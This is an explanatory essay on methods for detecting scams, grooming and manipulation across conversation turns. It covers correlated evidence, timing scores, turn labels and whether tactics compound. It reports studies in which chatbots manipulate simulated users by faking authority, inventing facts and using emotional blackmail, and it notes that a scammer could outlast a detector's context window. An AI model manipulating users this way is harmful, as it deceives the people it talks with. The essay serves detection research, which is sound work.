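A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms before it warns anyone. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) applies this rule in a system for catching adults who groom children online. The system classifies a sliding window of 50 messages and warns only when enough of the last ten windows look dangerous. This would remove nearly all false alarms if the windows were independent, but neighbouring windows share almost all their messages, so one misleading phrase can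 affect all ten.

### Ten weak clues

Turns in a conversation depend on each other, so treating each one as separate evidence can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose every turn contains a cue that is 1.5 times as likely in a scam as in an honest conversation. One such turn raises a 1% chance of a scam to only about 1.5%. Ten turns, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. That would raise the odds from 1:99 to about 58:99, which is a 37% chance.

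But the turns of a call repeat one another. Once Daniel has said he works for the bank, he will naturally go on talking about cards and accounts, as a real employee would, and the fifth mention adds little to the first. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a series is worth when neighbouring values have a correlation of r:

effective number = n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

With a correlation of 0.6, ten turns provide as much evidence as 10 × 0.4 / 1.6, or 2.5, independent turns. The odds of a scam then rise by a factor of 1.5²·⁵, about 2.8, and the chance of a scam is about 3%. A detector that treated the turns as independent would output 37%.

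The 3% is approximate. The formula assumes that the correlation stays constant and that each value depends directly only on the one before. Researchers use the formula to correct significance tests, so using it as an exponent here is a shortcut.

A detector that counts weak cues would miss the effect of combining them, however well it corrected for correlation between repeated cues. In the call from Daniel, the closing time is almost no evidence of a scam on its own, but it is strong evidence after the offer of a new account. Suppose one scam call in five contains that combination and only one honest call in a thousand does. The combination is then 200 times as likely in a scam call and would raise a 1% chance of a scam to 67%.

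In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tested how much dependence between turns distorts research on manipulation, using 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of turns. A language model labelled the chatbots' replies, for example as manipulative or not, and Schessl looked for associations between these labels and 66 measures of the text. Some measures described a single step, such as how far the meaning moved from one turn to the next. Others were running totals, which change little between turns. For the running totals, the average correlation between neighbouring turns was 0.93, so by the formula for effective sample size, the 11,639 pairs were equivalent to about 435 independent observations.

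Treating the turns as independent produced 81 significant associations. Schessl then applied the formula above and a second correction, which resamples whole conversations instead of single turns. Only 47 associations remained significant under both corrections, and the other 34 (42%) did not.

An association that fails the stricter test may still be real. In 50 conversations that Schessl had set aside, 57% of the associations that passed the corrections appeared again, but so did 30% of those that failed. The corrections may also be too lenient, because resampling conversations treats two chats by the same person as independent, and there were only five people.

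The published counts for the main label don't support Schessl's claim that autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring turns, is "the decisive factor" in whether a finding holds up. Measures with an average correlation of 0.21 or less failed in 9 of 20 cases, and those with 0.35 or more failed in 8 of 24. The study still gives good reason to correct for dependence, which 26 of the roughly 30 recent papers Schessl surveyed did not do. But the 42% could be quite different in another set of conversations.

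### Early warnings and correct ones

A detector that warned the customer at turn 2 would have almost no evidence, and one that waited until after turn 6 would be too late. Researchers who study online grooming have done the most to turn this trade-off into a score. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, use a measure that reduces F1 according to how many turns (l) pass before the warning:

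penalty = 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1))) − 1

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median penalty)

The number p controls how fast the penalty grows. If the penalty reaches one half at turn 21, a detector with an F1 of 0.80 that typically warns at turn 21 scores 0.40, while a less accurate one with an F1 of 0.60 that warns at turn 11 scores 0.44. If the penalty instead reaches one half at turn 101, the scores are 0.71 and 0.57, so the more accurate detector scores higher. The choice of p should therefore depend on how quickly harm follows, which may be within minutes in a bank call or over weeks in a romance scam. Any timing score should also be compared with that of a program that ignores the words, since counting turns alone did surprisingly well in PreScam.

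The penalty covers only the chats that a detector flags correctly, so a detector that catches obvious cases at once and misses all those that build slowly will look fast.

### Which turns get the label

A detector that warns during a conversation has to learn from conversations cut off partway. The easiest way to make training data is to copy the label of the whole conversation to each of its turns. "Is now a good time?" is then labeled a scam when Daniel says it and honest when a real employee does. The model either learns nothing from the greeting or picks up some accidental difference between the two sets of calls.

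An and colleagues measured the damage. They had grooming chats in which earlier researchers had labelled the turns by strategy. Exchanging personal information counted as harmless, because ordinary conversations also contain it, while introducing sexual topics or trying to arrange a meeting counted as risky. The test set had 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones. The scores below are for whole chats, and an alarm in a grooming chat counts as correct only if it comes at a risky turn:

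| Model and training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sliding windows, chat labels | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| RoBERTa, chat label copied to every turn | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| RoBERTa, turn labels | 0.202 | 1.000 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| RoBERTa, turn labels and a reward for good timing | 0.475 | 0.983 | 0.641 | 0.365 |

Copying the label gave a precision of 0.001, lower than the 0.006 that a program would get by calling every chat grooming, because many of the alarms in real grooming chats came at harmless turns. The last row adds reinforcement learning, in which a correct warning earns the model a reward that shrinks as time passes and a wrong one earns an equal penalty. This more than doubled precision. However, when An and colleagues counted any alarm in a grooming chat as correct, the model without the reward did better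 (F1 of 0.775 against 0.705), so the reward helped mainly by moving alarms to more suitable turns.

The near-perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because the grooming chats average 2,050 turns, while the normal ones, which are short segments of longer chats, average only 36. A program that flagged 2% of turns at random would flag practically every grooming chat and about half of the normal ones. Precision would probably fall if the test used full-length normal chats. The best model typically gave its warning within the first 20% of a grooming chat, but in a chat of 2,050 turns that could still mean about 400 turns of contact before the warning.

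EARS, the detector for customers' calls with their bank, uses labels that change only when evidence of a scam appears, instead of copying one label to every turn. In training, Ma and colleagues weight the turn where the label changes two and a half times as heavily as small talk. EARS has to estimate when that change happens, and some of its errors come from estimating it wrongly. When they gave the ELECTRA-based version the phase of each turn, it named the type of scam correctly in 79% of turns, up from 75%.

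People may also disagree about where the evidence starts. In the call from Daniel, an annotator who knows the ending might choose turn 3, when Daniel asks the customer to open her app, while one who reads the call as it unfolds might wait until turn 5 or 6. A detector trained on labels chosen with hindsight could learn to warn before a careful listener would have reason to.

### The other speaker's replies

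Suppose the customer answers turn 5 with "I'd rather ring the bank myself." A real employee would tell her to use the number on her card. If Daniel instead says the money will be gone by then, his reply reveals more than all six of his original turns. It makes sense only as a response to her suggestion, so a detector that reads only the caller's side would miss most of its meaning.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their labels cover the predator's strategy but not the victim's state or responses. PreScam and EARS do use the victim's side, but a reply can mislead. "Yes, of course" may show trust or just good manners, and someone who has stopped believing the caller may stay on the line out of curiosity.

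*CogManip* tries to address this by scoring change from a starting point. An AI judge first identifies the user's position, way of judging things and emotional limits at the start of a four-turn dialogue, then rates from 0 to 1 how intact they remain at the end. Under its instructions, hesitation or a softer tone doesn't count as change; the user must have changed how they understand the situation, see its risks or reach a decision. The judge must also consider the whole dialogue, because a chatbot may prepare a tactic in one turn and complete it two turns later. By this method, the customer has changed a great deal, because she began the call believing that her money was safe where it was and ended it believing she had to move it.

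She would have changed just as much if the call had been genuine and someone really had copied her card.

The figures in *CogManip* are less convincing than the idea. Higher manipulation scores correlated strongly with lower resistance (−0.89 across 65 averages), but the same judge gave both scores in a single answer, so its rating of the chatbot could easily have influenced its rating of the user. The user was also a language model, GPT-4o, instructed to waver 30–60% of the time when the chatbot exploited its weaknesses.

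The judge had another advantage because it could read the chatbot's private reasoning as well as its replies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also relies on inside information, because its chatbot tells the interface which tactic it plans to use. The designers tried a classifier that used only the text, but agreement was poor (kappa below 0.11). A detector for phone calls would have to work without this information, because a human scammer doesn't disclose which tactic comes next.

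### Whether tactics really compound

The call from Daniel shows only that some tactics are hard to recognise without the earlier turns. That is different from tactics compounding, where authority followed by small commitments makes urgency more powerful than it would otherwise be. *CogManip* found that chatbots tended to blur concepts early, fake authority and invent facts in the middle, and use emotional blackmail late. The order alone doesn't show that the early tactics made the later ones work better.

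In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by asking people what they believed after every message from a persuader. They analysed 255 completed rounds, each with a different participant. In most versions, GPT-5 (which newer models have replaced) had four turns to argue against the person's initial view of a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's turns and at the end.

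Moore and colleagues grouped people by how their beliefs changed over the conversation and found two patterns. In one group of 44 people, beliefs barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other group of 40, they ended about 44 points closer, but most of the movement came early, and people then moved part of the way back. If each turn had made the next more effective, later changes should have been larger.

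This is evidence against simple compounding, but not strong evidence. The statistical method sorts people into groups whether or not distinct types exist, and Moore and colleagues say the division largely reflects how far people moved overall. Someone who has already moved 40 points also has less room to move further. GPT-5 may have used its best argument first, and people may have kept their answers steady because they were asked the same question repeatedly. Above all, GPT-5 was arguing about opinions, not posing as a bank or collecting small favours before asking for money.

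Among 32 participants in the study's standard version, those whose persuader relied more on authority and credibility changed their beliefs less (p = 0.048). Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier study. As with the appeals to fear in the Gemini experiments, the persuader may have been reacting to resistance. Still, the result does not support the idea that establishing authority makes later turns more persuasive.

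Simulated people would be a poor substitute for real ones in such experiments. Moore and colleagues had ordinary language models play the person being persuaded, and compared GPT-5 with a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The repetition persuaded the simulated people more than GPT-5 did. This is a good reason to be cautious about *CogManip*'s simulated user too, although the models differ.

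A direct test of compounding would vary the early tactics separately. Volunteers could all receive the same final request, after a call that included a claim of authority, requests for small commitments, both or neither. Suppose 10% agreed to the final request when the call used neither tactic, and 15% when it used either one alone. If the effects added up, about 20% would agree when it used both. A rate of 35% would be clear evidence of compounding. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with a realistic scam call, perhaps partly because it is hard to do ethically.

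### What a longer conversation gives away

A longer conversation also gives the manipulator more chances to contradict an earlier message, push too hard or respond badly to a question. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) criticises earlier phishing warnings for relying on "snapshot-based signals" from isolated moments, which do little to help people see how a risk develops. A detector that remembers the conversation can use evidence that a snapshot leaves out, such as contradictions between messages.

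The results for scam chats support this, since Adnan and colleagues caught far more scams by reading whole transcripts than by judging messages separately. Using more context didn't appear to delay warnings. The part of their system that follows the conversation raised its first alarm at message 5 on average, compared with message 8 for the part that judges single messages. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because each covers only the scams that part caught.

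Schessl's data contain a similar result. Averaging the best single measure over recent turns, with more weight on the latest, doubled its correlation with manipulation from 0.08 to 0.16. It also made neighbouring turns much more alike, so the 11,639 pairs were worth only about 2,000 independent ones. After correcting for this, the 95% interval was 0.12 to 0.20, so the improvement did not come only from counting the same evidence twice. Schessl suggests that running totals are suited to judging whether a whole conversation is manipulative, while changes from one turn to the next are better for finding the turn where something happened.

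Some detectors cannot read a whole conversation. The grooming models receive at most the previous 50 turns of chats that run to thousands. EARS can read about 512 word fragments, which is enough for its average call but not for the longest ones. A scammer could introduce himself as a bank employee, chat until the detector can no longer read the introduction, and then make his request. Current language models can read far longer transcripts, but they still have to connect a mention of a closing time with an introduction made an hour earlier.

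A detector that remembers earlier turns can also raise fewer false alarms. It can keep one running score for the conversation and warn once, when the score passes a threshold, instead of judging each turn separately. Researchers would run it on, say, 1,000 honest conversations, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only 20 of the conversations cross it. If the detector still caught every scam and 1% of conversations were scams, about a third of its alarms would be right, compared with one in 50 for the detector that judged every turn separately. The honest conversations would have to be as long as those the detector will be used on, because a longer conversation gives the score more chances to cross the threshold.
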